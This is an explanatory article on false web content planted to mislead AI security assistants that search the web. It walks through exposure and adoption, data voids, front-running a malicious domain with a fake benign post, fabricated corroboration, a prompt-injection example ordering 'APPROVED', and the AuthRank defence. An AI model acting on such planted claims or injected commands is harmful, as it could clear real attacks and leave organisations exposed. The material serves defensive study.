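# Fake threat research and web content planted to mislead security assistants that search the web

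## How security assistants search the web and what planted content is

Planted threat research is false web content about a cyberattack, its tools or the people behind it, which an attacker publishes to mislead investigators. It can be a blog post in the style of a security company, a page that rates a website as safe, or a reply on a technical forum. Security teams now use security assistants, which are systems based on a language model that help investigate security alerts, either by answering an analyst's questions or by working through a case as agents. Some of these assistants search the open web and can use a false page they find there as evidence.

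A planted page is public web content that someone publishes or alters to put a false claim in front of a reader or an assistant. To do harm, the page must appear in the assistant's search results (exposure), and the assistant must then rely on the false claim in its reasoning or answer (adoption). Researchers have tested both mainly on general search agents and rarely on security assistants. How well their results apply to a security assistant depends a good deal on whether it searches the open web, which vendors don't always disclose.

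### One alert, from the log to the verdict

Alerts go to an organization's security operations center (SOC), which monitors its computers and networks. Junior analysts sort them first, a step called triage. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), they assess whether an alert is valid and how severe it is, partly by comparing it with threat intelligence, which is reports and data about attackers, their tools and their indicators. An indicator is a technical trace that an analyst can look up, such as a domain name, an IP address, or a file hash (a short string computed from a file's contents that in practice identifies the file). Analysts set aside the false alarms and pass the rest to more senior colleagues.

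An assistant does this work in a loop. In *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI investigators, one version of the agent must write out a thought about the state of the case, call one or more tools, read the results, and repeat. The tools cover security logs, user identities, email and threat intelligence, but not web search.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, published in February 2026 at a workshop of the security conference NDSS, traces a real investigation by the SOC AI Companion, an assistant they built for a university SOC. The alert was about a computer inside the network that had contacted an outside address over an encrypted connection. A detection rule tied the traffic to a domain that it labelled as a control server for a backdoor. The agent first pulled the matching network logs. It then looked up the domain and the address on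 VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security products. Of 95 products, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the address. With three more queries to internal systems, the agent traced the address in the log to the individual device and its owner. In its final report, it called the computer likely compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

The agent had a Google search tool and did not use it in this trace. With 17 detections in hand it hardly needed to. Suppose instead that an attacker had registered the domain the week before and no product had flagged it yet. A structured lookup would still return something. DomainTools' *MCP tools reference*, which documents a domain-data service that AI assistants can query, lists a risk score from 0 to 100, the registration date, the registrar, IP addresses, name servers and certificate details. Such fields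 can establish that a domain is new and where it is hosted. They seldom explain what it is for. (Some of them also contain text that the domain's owner chose, the title of the website for instance, so a structured lookup is not wholly free of the attacker's words.)

At this point, the assistant may search the web. It writes a short query, often containing the domain or file hash, and a search service returns a list of links with titles and brief extracts, called snippets. Some systems answer from the snippets, while others open the pages and read them in full. A snippet may show the claim that a domain is harmless without the author, date or evidence. The full page supplies that context, but it also brings in more text that an attacker may have written. If the domain is new enough, its name may be a data void, a search term about which little reliable information has been published.

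The loop ends in a verdict of malicious, benign or unknown, and assistants increasingly cite sources for it. Google's *Agentic Platform* describes a threat intelligence chat in which the analyst can open each tool call, including calls to a "Google Search Tool", and a side panel separates references to Google's threat intelligence database from references to the web. An analyst who opens the panel can see that a verdict rests on, say, one unknown blog, but a link to a planted page looks much like a link to a genuine one.

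### Which assistants search the open web

Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for analysts and IT administrators, gets outside data through plugins. Microsoft's *Describe Security Copilot plugins* divides them into Microsoft products, other companies' security services, websites, and plugins that customers build themselves. The website plugins supply "industry information from the public web", connect anonymously and need no configuration. Microsoft's plugin overview lists only one entry under websites, "Public web", without describing it. Microsoft says that users can turn plugins on and off and that Copilot automatically uses the available ones.

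In the overview and the training module, Microsoft does not name the search engine, specify what sort of prompt triggers a web search, or disclose whether the model receives snippets or whole pages. Microsoft does explain that a different product, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, composes a short query from the user's prompt and sends it to Bing. Security Copilot may work the same way, but that is a guess. An analyst can learn something about individual cases from Security Copilot's process log, which shows its intermediate steps and which Microsoft recommends using to double-check processes and sources.

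Google's Triage and Investigation agent, part of Google Security Operations, gets its outside information from Google Threat Intelligence and VirusTotal. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, report that it had handled over 5 million alerts by June 2026 and saved 29 minutes of a typical 30-minute analysis. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, it has tools to search the customer's own security data, check indicators against those two services, explain command lines, and reconstruct which program on a computer started which other program. By default it begins five minutes after an alert and runs for at most 20 minutes, stopping early if the first assessment puts the alert at low risk. It then labels the alert a true or false positive and adds a confidence level. WendyWillner (2025),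 a Google staff member, announced the public preview in *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* and defined a false positive as an alert without substantial evidence to justify further human review. A real attack mislabeled as a false positive could therefore go without human review.

Google Cloud's guide to the agent does not mention open-web search or rule it out. In the documented process, the agent uses Google's own threat intelligence, so a planted page would first have to influence that collection. The collection can include public writing. Ramsey and Chakravarty list open-source detection repositories and blogs among the threat intelligence that feeds another Google agent, which drafts detection rules. They do not explain how Google vets a blog before an agent uses it.

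Google's Agentic Platform, the chat with the two-part source panel, does search the web. Google promotes it for some of the same work as the triage agent, including judging a file hash, IP address or domain and explaining the verdict. So a Google customer may have one assistant with documented exposure to the open web and another without it, and they would learn little about the second by testing the first.

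The SOC AI Companion is more transparent than the commercial products in some respects, since Banstola and colleagues list Google search among its tools and print most of its instructions. It runs gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, on local hardware so that sensitive data stays inside the organization. The printed instructions direct the model to use VirusTotal without relying on it too heavily, but contain no rule for when to search Google. Banstola and colleagues also don't report how often the agent searched Google or how much of each page it read. Their evaluation covered eight tickets, which two of the researchers, serving as analysts, processed both by hand and with the agent. Seven went faster with the agent. This shows that such a tool can work in a real SOC, but the evaluation included no false web content, so it doesn't show how the tool would handle it.

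### Blue Helix, step by step

The fullest public account of a security system that reads the open web is *Blue Helix* (2025), from the network security company Infoblox. It describes an in-house prototype that collects threat intelligence rather than triaging alerts. The prototype's task is closer to the research workflow in *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which consists of sorting public reports, searching more deeply, and drafting a new report. But the prototype performs most of the steps that a web-searching triage assistant would need, and Infoblox documents each of them.

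Blue Helix starts with a goal that people have written in advance. A planning agent turns the goal into a set of web queries, typically 25 to 30, each shorter than four words. After the searches, the system scores every query by how many useful results it produced and whether the pages contained indicators. When new queries stop producing useful results, Blue Helix switches to a genetic algorithm, which picks high-scoring queries, joins them in pairs, has a language model vary the wording, and searches again. As Infoblox describes it, the score does not depend on whether the indicators later turned out to be correct, so a fabricated report with a long list of indicators could in principle steer the next round of searches toward its own vocabulary.

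Blue Helix searches DuckDuckGo through an automated Firefox browser. An agent drops links it has already investigated and compares the remaining results with the goal. If a page passes, the system takes screenshots as it scrolls through the whole page and converts them to text, which also captures indicators that appear only in diagrams. It separately extracts text from the page's HTML, partly to correct errors in the image conversion. It processes PDF files in a similar way. Because Blue Helix reads full pages rather than snippets, anything a planted page displays can reach the model.

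After the capture, one agent discards text that does not fit the goal, and another applies the same test to the HTML before it writes a report. Like the earlier check, both test for relevance, and a competent fake would be written to be relevant. Infoblox describes no step that checks who published a page, how long the site has existed, or whether a second source reached the same finding independently. The system produces a feed of network indicators from the past 30 days, with the associated attackers and campaigns where the pages name them.

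A second agent then prepares the findings for Infoblox's internal database. The developers require it to start by checking whether the indicator is already in the database, whether it appears in customers' traffic, and whether it is on the internal allow list. They found that nearly every investigation needs these lookups and did not want the agent to skip one. This type of allow list usually holds indicators that a security product should not block, and is different from an allowlist of websites that an assistant may search. Checking it offers some protection against planted reports that falsely accuse a well-known legitimate domain, but would do little for a small company's domain that nobody had listed.

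Finally, the agent fills in the same submission form that human analysts use and marks it "pending" so that a person can edit, approve or reject it. This is the only point in the documented process at which a human judges the content. Infoblox plans to remove this step as trust in the system grows, so that submissions "will immediately become active in the database without the need for review". The company compares this to the way one treats a new hire. The comparison has a weakness, because a record of good submissions from a time when nobody was planting pages for Blue Helix is weak evidence of how it would perform once someone started.

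### The false claims at issue

An attacker who publishes false threat research may want an assistant to accept any of three claims:

- An indicator is benign. A post might present a domain that receives stolen data as part of an ordinary advertising network. If the assistant adopts the claim, it may recommend closing the alert.
- A tool is legitimate. A page might describe a program that gives an intruder remote control of a computer as routine support software. The security team might then leave it installed.
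- Another party is responsible. A report might assign an attacker's servers to a rival criminal group or to a foreign intelligence service. This is a false attribution, attribution being a claim about who is behind an attack, a tool or a piece of infrastructure.

The first two can lead directly to a wrong verdict. The third can send the response after the wrong opponent even when everyone agrees that the activity is malicious. It is also often the hardest to check from inside an organization, because logs can show that a supposed advertising domain received gigabytes of internal files but rarely identify who was behind it.

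In one example from Infoblox, the Blue Helix agent had to link new indicators to the Russian group ColdRiver but found no entry under that name in the database. It searched the descriptions of known attackers for the word "Russian", got many results, and matched the indicators to a group based on one passage. Infoblox considers the match correct, but it depended on text describing the attackers, which a planted report can also supply.

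### False evidence, injected instructions and other sources of error

Much of the research on attacks against web-reading AI deals with indirect prompt injection rather than planted pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as a class of attacks in which outside content contains instructions and the model follows them. In an example from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the text of a web page orders the model to reply only with the word "APPROVED". The order may be in plain sight or in a comment in the page's code that an ordinary visitor never sees. The essential feature of these attacks is that the page gives the model a command, which is often hidden but doesn't have to be.

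A planted page, as the term is used here, makes a false claim rather than giving the assistant a command. For example, it might state that a certain domain belongs to a printer manufacturer's update service. The assistant searches the web for such statements, so it is doing its job when it takes one into account, and the attack lies entirely in the statement being false. The Decoder reports that a Google DeepMind study makes a similar distinction between hidden instructions, which it classes as "content injection traps", and authoritative-sounding content that distorts an agent's conclusions, which it calls "semantic manipulation traps". The same page can contain both.

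*Voluntary Servitude* (2026) notes that defences against injection train models to ignore instructions in retrieved data, or look for signs of injection in a model's internal activity. Neither method targets false claims that contain no instructions. Similarly, Microsoft Security Copilot's optional detection of indirect prompt injection may well stop a page that orders the model to approve a file, but there is no obvious reason why it should stop a page that wrongly describes the file as safe. *Voluntary Servitude* also cites a 2026 experiment by Caville and colleagues in which declarative claims outperformed injected commands when the retrieved sources stayed the same. If that holds for security assistants, false claims are a stronger attack than injected commands and are also harder to filter.

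Poisoned training data affects a model before anyone asks it a question. Someone might spread false descriptions of a hacking tool through text that a future model learns from, and the finished model might then call the tool legitimate without searching. According to *ToxicRAG* (2026), conventional data poisoning changes the model's learned parameters, whereas false statements in retrieved material can change an answer without changing the parameters. Taking down a planted page therefore removes it from later searches once the search engine updates its index, but does not remove a false claim that a model has already learned. The categories can overlap over time, since a planted page that stays online may end up in training data.

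A security assistant can be wrong even when nobody has tried to deceive it, as another of the tickets that Banstola and colleagues describe shows. An alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attempt to smuggle database commands into a web request. The SOC AI Companion treated the detection rule and VirusTotal's results as strong evidence, declared the traffic malicious, and recommended isolating the computer. An analyst then told it to look at the traffic itself. The request was for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, which had set off the rule, and the agent changed its conclusion to a likely false positive. A web page can also contain honest mistakes, such as when a researcher misreads a log or copies an outdated list, and readers often can't tell from the text alone whether its author was mistaken or lying.

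## What a planted page must achieve to change a verdict

A planted page can change a verdict only if four things happen in order. The assistant must search the open web, the search must return the page (exposure), the assistant must rely on the page's false claim (adoption), and the claim must outweigh the other evidence in the case. Nobody appears to have measured all four steps on a single security assistant, but the theory is simple enough to work through with invented numbers.

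### The chain of conditions

An early paper, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), gives two conditions for a false text to work against retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages from a database and a language model answers from them. The system must retrieve the text for the attacker's chosen question, and the model, having read it, must give the attacker's chosen answer. The paper assumes that the attacker can add texts to the database and that every question triggers a retrieval.

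Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, note that no page on the open web is certain to come up in a search, however relevant it is. They tested agents that write research reports on subjects such as restaurants and antivirus software. To compute the chance that a report mentions the attacker's product, they multiply the chance that the agent is exposed to the planted content by the chance of a mention given that exposure. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested product recommendations and looked more closely at what happens after exposure. They use the term "recovery" for cases in which an agent accepts a false claim partway through, looks for independent evidence, and drops the claim before it answers.

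A security verdict needs one more factor for whether the assistant searches at all, and another for the evidence that doesn't come from the web:

P(changed verdict) = P(search) × P(exposure | search) × P(adoption | exposure) × P(outweighing | adoption)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 alerts about an attacker's domains and searches the web for 500 of them. If the planted page comes up in 60% of those searches, the assistant is exposed to it 300 times. If the assistant adopts the page's claim in half of those cases, and the claim outweighs the other evidence in 30% of the resulting 150, the page changes 45 verdicts. In the formula, this is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045, or 4.5%.

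The first factor is zero for an assistant without web search, at least until planted content gets into the databases it uses. An assistant that can search may decide for itself whether to do so. The four general chatbots that Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues audited in April 2025 worked this way, according to an appendix to their paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025).

The factors have to be conditional because the steps tend to succeed and fail together. An assistant probably searches most when its structured lookups return little, which is also when it has the least evidence to check a false claim against. Suppose that half of the alerts concern well-documented domains, where the four steps succeed with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and half concern new domains, where the probabilities are 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The attacker changes 0.06% of the verdicts in the first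 half and 21.6% in the second, or about 10.8% overall. Averaging each step across the two halves and multiplying the averages (0.5, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.3) would give 3.4%, less than a third of the true figure. For the same reason, one can't use an adoption rate from a study of restaurant recommendations in the formula for new domains.

### Data voids

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines a data void as a search term for which the relevant material is scarce, missing or deeply flawed. Searches range from "basketball", which has a vast amount of relevant material, to a random string of letters, which has none, with a long tail of rare searches in between.

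One of Golebiewski and boyd's examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page consisted mostly of pages that weather, property and directory services generate automatically for every town. Golebiewski and boyd judged that someone with a new website and a little search engine optimization could reach that first page fairly easily. On Bing, searchers opened the second page of results for less than 3% of queries.

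Less has been written about a domain that an attacker registered last week than about Harrold-Oklaunion, which at least has Wikipedia entries, court records and a few news stories. Hardly anyone but the owner has had a reason to write about the domain, apart from services that automatically list registration data. The hash of a newly made file will in practice never have appeared anywhere, and changing a single byte of the file produces a different hash. But a hash is a less convenient subject for a planted page than a domain, because an attacker who alters the file for each victim would need a new page each time.

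The attacker has two further advantages. An assistant that investigates a domain will probably put the domain's name in its search query, and the attacker chose that name. By contrast, *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that attackers of research agents usually can't know the search queries, because the agent writes and rewrites them itself. The attacker also doesn't have to lure anyone to the search term, because the attack sets off the alert and the alert prompts the search. The manipulators whom Golebiewski and boyd describe had to lure people to a phrase, for example by mentioning it on talk radio or slipping it into Wikipedia.

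A void also makes adoption more likely. Zou and colleagues designed each false text so that the model would give the wrong answer when it read that text and nothing else. This is close to what happens in a void, whereas on a well-covered subject the model would read genuine passages too. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) suggests that when a system retrieves more passages but the number of false ones stays at five, the additional genuine passages may dilute or override the false ones. This was an expectation, since the experiment measured how well a detector worked and not how often the attack succeeded. There may be no genuine passages to retrieve about a week-old domain.

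Research on political disinformation offers some evidence that voids matter to AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked false claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 of them, or 5%, supported the false claim. Links to the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread such claims, appeared in 34 answers. Of these, 14 were answers to very specific questions from an earlier report, and 20 were answers to questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none, whereas an even spread across all 13 questions would have given about eight. The evidence is thin because there were so few questions and nearly all the links came from Copilot, but the result is in the direction the theory predicts.

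The chatbot used the link to support the false claim in only four of the 34 answers. A security assistant may accept false claims more often, because a political falsehood often conflicts with what the model has learned, whereas the model has learned nothing about a domain that didn't exist last week. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that gaps in reliable information explain the links better than deliberate manipulation does. Both explanations apply when an attacker registers a domain and then writes about it, because the attacker creates the gap and fills it.

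### Front-running

Data voids close as people publish on the topic. In November 2017, after a gunman attacked a church in the little-known town of Sutherland Springs, Texas, manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to tie the town and the gunman to "Antifa". According to Golebiewski and boyd, they influenced the first page of search results within hours, before reporters had published much. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the Antifa claim to far-right media, but search pages cut off the attribution. An assistant that answers from search snippets could miss a qualification in the same way.

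The manipulators in that case had to publish before the press did. An attacker who chooses both the domain and the day of the attack can avoid that competition by front-running, which means publishing a false account of an indicator before the attack that uses it. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested one such fake post in *AuthRank* and reason that no genuine documents about a new domain would exist yet. The planted page then needs to remain credible only until victims and researchers publish their own findings. That may be long enough, since triage can begin within minutes of an alert.

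In a later edition of their report, Golebiewski and boyd describe a closely related tactic, "strategic new terms". Manipulators coin a phrase and surround it with content before bringing it to a wider public. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* compares this to a new brand picking a name that nobody else uses online, except that the manipulators built a whole environment around the phrase instead of a single website. A malicious domain is a coined term of this kind, although its owner wants only investigators to find the content.

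Front-running works because the planted page is dated early, but the early date can also make the page look suspicious. Security researchers write about a domain because something drew their attention to it. If a detailed post clears a domain that no product had flagged and no customer had asked about, an analyst may well wonder what prompted the author to investigate.

### What a page that clears a domain is worth

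Intelligence analysts have long had to deal with evidence that an opponent controls. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) recommends judging each item of evidence by how well it separates the possible explanations, which means asking how probable the evidence would be if each explanation were true. His example, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement had no value as evidence, because he might promise restraint and then retaliate, or threaten retaliation and then do nothing.

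The likelihood ratio measures how much a page should change the odds that a domain is benign. For a page that describes the domain as benign, it is the probability of finding such a page if the domain is benign, divided by the probability of finding one if it is malicious. Multiplying the odds that the domain is benign before reading the page by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose that such pages exist for 2% of benign domains and 1% of malicious ones. The ratio is 2, so finding a page doubles the odds that the domain is benign. If the assistant started at even odds, the probability of benign rises from 50% to 67%. If it started at 20%, the probability rises to 33%, and the domain is still more likely to be malicious. Now suppose that attackers publish pages for 5% of their domains instead. The ratio falls to 2/5, or 0.4, and a page with the same words lowers the probability of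 benign from 50% to 29%, so the assistant should be more suspicious than if it had found nothing.

A page's value as evidence depends on how often attackers write such pages, which an assistant can't learn by reading the text carefully. Nobody seems to have measured what percentage of benign domains or of malicious domains have such pages. An assistant that takes a page at face value and raises its probability that a domain is benign from 20% to 90% implicitly assumes that such pages are 36 times as common for benign domains as for malicious ones. That might be realistic for reports from an established laboratory with its own website and a long record, but it is hard to believe for anonymous blogs, which attackers can easily create.

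Heuer suggests rating how easily someone could have faked each piece of evidence, and how much reason they had to. He also warns against dismissing deception because no sign of it has turned up, since a well-planned deception leaves few signs. Applied without limit, that warning would make every reassuring page suspect and every investigation endless. Heuer says an analyst may drop the idea of deception if a systematic search for evidence of it finds nothing. For a page on a new domain, the search could cover who published it, when, and whether the author has written about anything else.

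### Ten pages by one author

A cautious assistant might look for a second opinion and find ten pages that clear the domain, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the pages were independent, it could multiply the ratios to get 1,024, which would raise the probability that the domain is benign from 1% to 91%. But if one person wrote all ten and would have written them whether or not the domain was malicious, the ratio for the whole set is still 2, and the probability rises only to 2%.

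Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves the point for human experts. Let H be the claim, X the first source's support for it and Y the second source's support. The likelihood ratio for both together is:

[P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] / [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)]

Goldman imagines a guru with a blind follower, who repeats whatever the guru believes, true or false. Both terms for Y therefore equal 1, and only the ratio for the guru remains. A follower who repeats the guru 80% of the time regardless of the truth also adds nothing, because the two 0.8 terms cancel. Once one source supports a claim, a second source's agreement counts only if that source is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A security company that ran the suspicious file in its own laboratory would meet this test, but a blogger who reworded somebody else's post would not.

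In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady argues that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. His objection has some merit where people choose whom to follow. Ten experienced analysts who repeat a report have picked it over others, and we may learn something about the report from their choice. But if nine websites repeat a tenth because the same person runs them all, there is no such choice, so the objection gives little reason to trust a planted page more because other pages repeat it.

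The assistant sees ten sites with ten names, even if one attacker planted them all. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show in *Too good to be true* that when seemingly independent evidence might share a hidden fault, even a small chance of one makes high confidence very hard to reach, and beyond some point more agreement can reduce confidence. Wide agreement about a week-old domain is already unusual. If ten pages clear one in 10,000 benign domains and one in 1,000 malicious ones, the likelihood ratio of benign to malicious is 0.1, and ten pages are far stronger grounds for suspicion than one. Luo and colleagues report that most research agents leave such judgments of credibility to the model. Bi and colleagues found in their tests that fabricated corroboration made false evidence harder for agents to recognize.

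### Why the attack may fail

A web page can't alter an organization's telemetry, the records that its computers and networks produce. Suppose the logs show a program collecting documents from a file server and sending gigabytes to the domain, and that this is 50 times as likely if the domain is malicious than if it is harmless. Starting from even odds, the logs raise the odds that the domain is malicious to 50 to 1. A planted page with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of harmless lowers them to 25 to 1, so the verdict doesn't change. The page has more influence early in an attack, when the logs may show only a few short connections to an unfamiliar domain, which a lot of harmless software also makes.

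The claim may also change how the assistant reads the logs. A program that contacts the same domain every hour could be malware checking in with its operator, but the contact looks normal once the assistant has accepted that the domain delivers software updates. Telemetry therefore protects best when it shows something the cover story can't explain, such as documents leaving the network. The assistant also has to check the telemetry, which the SOC AI Companion failed to do with the harmless image request until an analyst stepped in.

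A planted page may never get as far as exposure, because search engines don't index every page and may take a long time to index a new site that nobody links to. If the page isn't in the index when the alert comes, it doesn't matter how convincing it is. An attacker can partly avoid this problem by posting on an established forum, a method for which Zhang and colleagues measured both exposure and mentions. They also assume that the attacker can use the same search engine as the agent. Such an attacker could notice that a page had failed to appear and delay the attack, so the planted pages behind real attacks might have better exposure than planted pages in general.

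Perhaps the strongest objection is that front-running requires attackers to name their own domain in public before they use it. New domains are useful to attackers largely because nobody is looking at them. A researcher who follows up on the post may discover that the domain shares a server with known malware and block it before the first victim connects. After an attack, investigators can also use the post as a lead, because its author knew about the domain early. An account name, a payment for hosting or a second domain in the same post could connect the author to other attacks.

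Whether planting a page is worth the risk depends on what the assistant would do without it. If the assistant already closes alerts about unknown domains when nothing else looks wrong, a planted page only adds to the attacker's risk. If it escalates unknown domains to an analyst, a page could help the attacker. On the invented figures above, the gain is 4.5 percentage points per alert. An attacker who thought the page would raise the chance of early discovery by much more than that would do better not to publish it, unless losing the domain hardly mattered, which may be true for some attackers because domains are cheap. The attacker risks less with a tool presented as legitimate software, because ordinary products have public websites and one more product page reveals little.

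### Shifting the blame

Less evidence contradicts a false attribution, because logs rarely show who runs a domain. Analysts work that out by comparing the attack with earlier ones, looking for shared servers or similar code, and they know about those earlier attacks largely from published reports. A planted report can therefore distort the material an assistant would use to check it.

The attacker is also less likely to expose themselves, because they can wait until the attack is public and the domain is on every blocklist before publishing a report that blames a rival. But by then genuine researchers may be writing about the same attack, so the planted report may not be the only one a search finds. The verdict will probably still be malicious, and the harm comes later, for instance if the security team searches its network for the rival's usual tools and misses the ones the attacker left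 behind.

False pages about well-known hacking groups may have to compete with genuine ones. Jia and colleagues asked a language model five questions about such groups, after adding ten false passages per question to a collection of about 300 excerpts. One set of false passages tied Cozy Bear, a group linked to Russia, to China. The search returned only one genuine article on Cozy Bear, from Wikipedia, but the model still answered Russia. It got four of the five questions right. On the fifth, about the purpose of the group Scattered Spider, the search returned only false passages and the model declined to answer. The model also had a credibility score for each source in all five cases, and Jia and colleagues give no results for these questions without the scores, so the Wikipedia article might not have been enough on its own. For a server that no genuine report has linked to any group, the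 model wouldn't have even one genuine source to weigh against the false ones.

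## An experiment with a fake research post about a malicious domain

Jia and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, tested front-running. They built a small RAG system for threat intelligence, gave it a fake research post that declared an attacker's still unused domain harmless, and asked it about the domain. The system answered from a fixed collection of documents and never searched the open web, so the experiment doesn't show whether a search engine would have returned the post. It tests whether the system would accept the post's false claim, and whether a credibility score for each document can prevent that.

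### The post and its evidence

The supposed author is "Eve Snoop", chief security officer of "ExampleSec", but neither the person nor the company exists. The post is laid out like a short company report, with a summary, an investigation, an analysis and guidance. In its story, several detection products flagged the domain, and Snoop's team investigated and found only an update server for a browser extension. The supposed false alarms explain why Snoop would have investigated a domain that nobody else had written about.

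The post imitates several kinds of evidence. Snoop claims to have captured network traffic, and a placeholder marks where the screenshot would go. The domain's IP addresses and certificate supposedly fit Akamai, a real company that distributes files and web pages for other businesses. Snoop also claims that none of 98 products on VirusTotal flagged the domain and that nothing connects it to known attackers. Snoop dismisses the alerts about the domain as mistakes, partly blaming crude detection rules, and advises security teams to suppress the alerts unless something else looks odd.

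These items differ greatly in their value as evidence. The VirusTotal result could well be genuine, because security products have no reason to flag a domain that no one has used yet. But a new malicious domain would get the same result as a new harmless one, so the result does little to distinguish them. The claim about Akamai is easier to test, since a lookup would show where the domain points, although an attacker who rented space from such a company could make this part true. Nobody outside ExampleSec could check the captured traffic. The test system had only its documents, but many security assistants can look up a domain themselves, and one that did so might have caught the lie about Akamai.

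### From "benign" to "unknown"

The system scores each passage in its collection by its similarity to the question. The best match, with a score of 0.84, came from the fake post. The model then answered that the domain was benign, citing three statements that "collectively" supported this: the conclusion of the investigation, the clean VirusTotal result and the absence of suspicious signs. All three came from the same post, so the model had counted one author's claims as three separate pieces of support.

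A fourth passage from the post contained the advice to suppress alerts, but the model didn't mention it. Judging from its explanation, the model accepted false claims as evidence rather than following a command.

Jia and colleagues then repeated the question with AuthRank (first called RAGRank), their method for scoring the credibility of documents. The fake post had an authority score of 0.05, and a legitimate document with a similarity of 0.68 and an authority of 0.21 ranked first. The model answered that it did not know whether the domain was connected to attackers or malware, which was correct because the collection held no reliable information about the domain.

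The scoring reordered the passages and also showed the model their authority values, with an instruction to prioritize high ones. The model's answer mentioned that instruction and the low authority of the most relevant documents. Jia and colleagues compare only the full method with no method, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new order. A plain warning to distrust unknown authors might have produced some of it. They also don't name the model, and a different one might have flagged the post as doubtful without the scoring or relied on it despite its score.

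### How the scoring works

AuthRank treats the collection as a network of documents linked by citations. Security posts often don't name their sources, so Jia and colleagues have three ways to find the links. They can use the citations that authors provide, infer citations with a language model, or check whether the claims in one document support those in another.

To infer a citation, the model reads two excerpts, lists the factual claims and keywords in each, and rates their overlap from 0 to 1. A rating of 1 means the second excerpt clearly builds on the first, for example by applying its findings to a new case. Two excerpts on unrelated problems get 0. Inferred citations run only from newer documents to older ones.

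The method then applies PageRank, which Page, Brin, Motwani and Winograd introduced for web pages in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998). They compare it to a surfer who moves around the web at random. In a collection of reports, imagine a reader who follows a random citation 85% of the time and jumps to a random document the other 15%. A document's authority A reflects how often the reader lands on it:

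A(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ A(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of documents and d is the damping factor, set at 0.85. The sum runs over every document q that cites p, and L(q) is the number of documents that q cites. A citation from q adds more to p's authority when q has high authority, and less when q cites many other documents.

Time decay then reduces the weight of older material, which may be out of date, and author credibility adjusts for who wrote a document. When someone asks a question, the system first shortlists twice as many passages as the model will read (ten if it reads five, for example), choosing them by similarity alone. It then reorders the shortlist by authority and keeps the top half. This excludes credible documents on the wrong subject, but also any good document that missed the shortlist, however credible its author.

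### A worked example

For example, a collection might contain four documents. The first is a security company's report on a criminal group, and the second is a news article that cites it. The third is a new report that cites both and reveals a domain the group has just begun to use. The fourth is a planted post about a different domain, with no citations to or from the others. No document cites the new report or the planted post, so each gets only the first term of the formula, 0.15/4 = 0.0375.

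The planted post and the new report both get this minimum. The new report divides its authority between two citations, so the news article gets 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.0375/2 = 0.0534. The original report gets the same contribution from the new report, plus 0.85 × 0.0534 from the article, which brings it to 0.0989. Before the adjustments for time and author, and after dividing each score by the total so that they add up to 100%, the result is:

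| Document | Cites | Authority | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | nothing | 0.0989 | 43.5% |
| News article | original report | 0.0534 | 23.5% |
| New report | original report, news article | 0.0375 | 16.5% |
| Planted post | nothing | 0.0375 | 16.5% |

The planted post is at the bottom, as intended. The honest new report is there too, because no later document has cited it yet.

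### Threat groups and general questions

AuthRank was also used for the five questions about known hacking groups. The model answered four of them correctly, despite ten false passages for each question. The false passages closely matched the questions, so many appeared in the results, but they had low authority.

The search returned only false passages for the fifth question, though elsewhere in the paper Jia and colleagues count one genuine article in the results for this group. The method is limited in such cases because reordering can't help when ten false passages fill a shortlist of ten. The only protection left was an "I don't know" answer from the model.

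The largest test used MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search questions with 8.8 million passages from web pages. Zou and colleagues chose 100 of the questions and wrote up to five false texts for each. On the poisoned questions, AuthRank raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. That is better evidence than five questions about hackers, but the MS MARCO questions are general ones with settled answers, and the collection usually contains a genuine passage for them, which does not exist for a new domain.

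The false texts in this test are also unusual because Zou and colleagues put the question itself at the start of each one so that the search would find it. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) removed the question from texts that Zou and colleagues had written for another dataset. The search still found 93% of them, but a published filter called RAGuard missed 76% of the false texts, up from 19% with the question included. Kumar and Sahaym did not test AuthRank, which uses a document's place in the network and may depend less on the question being there. But the model that infers citations reads the text, so the result on MS MARCO would be more convincing with the questions removed.

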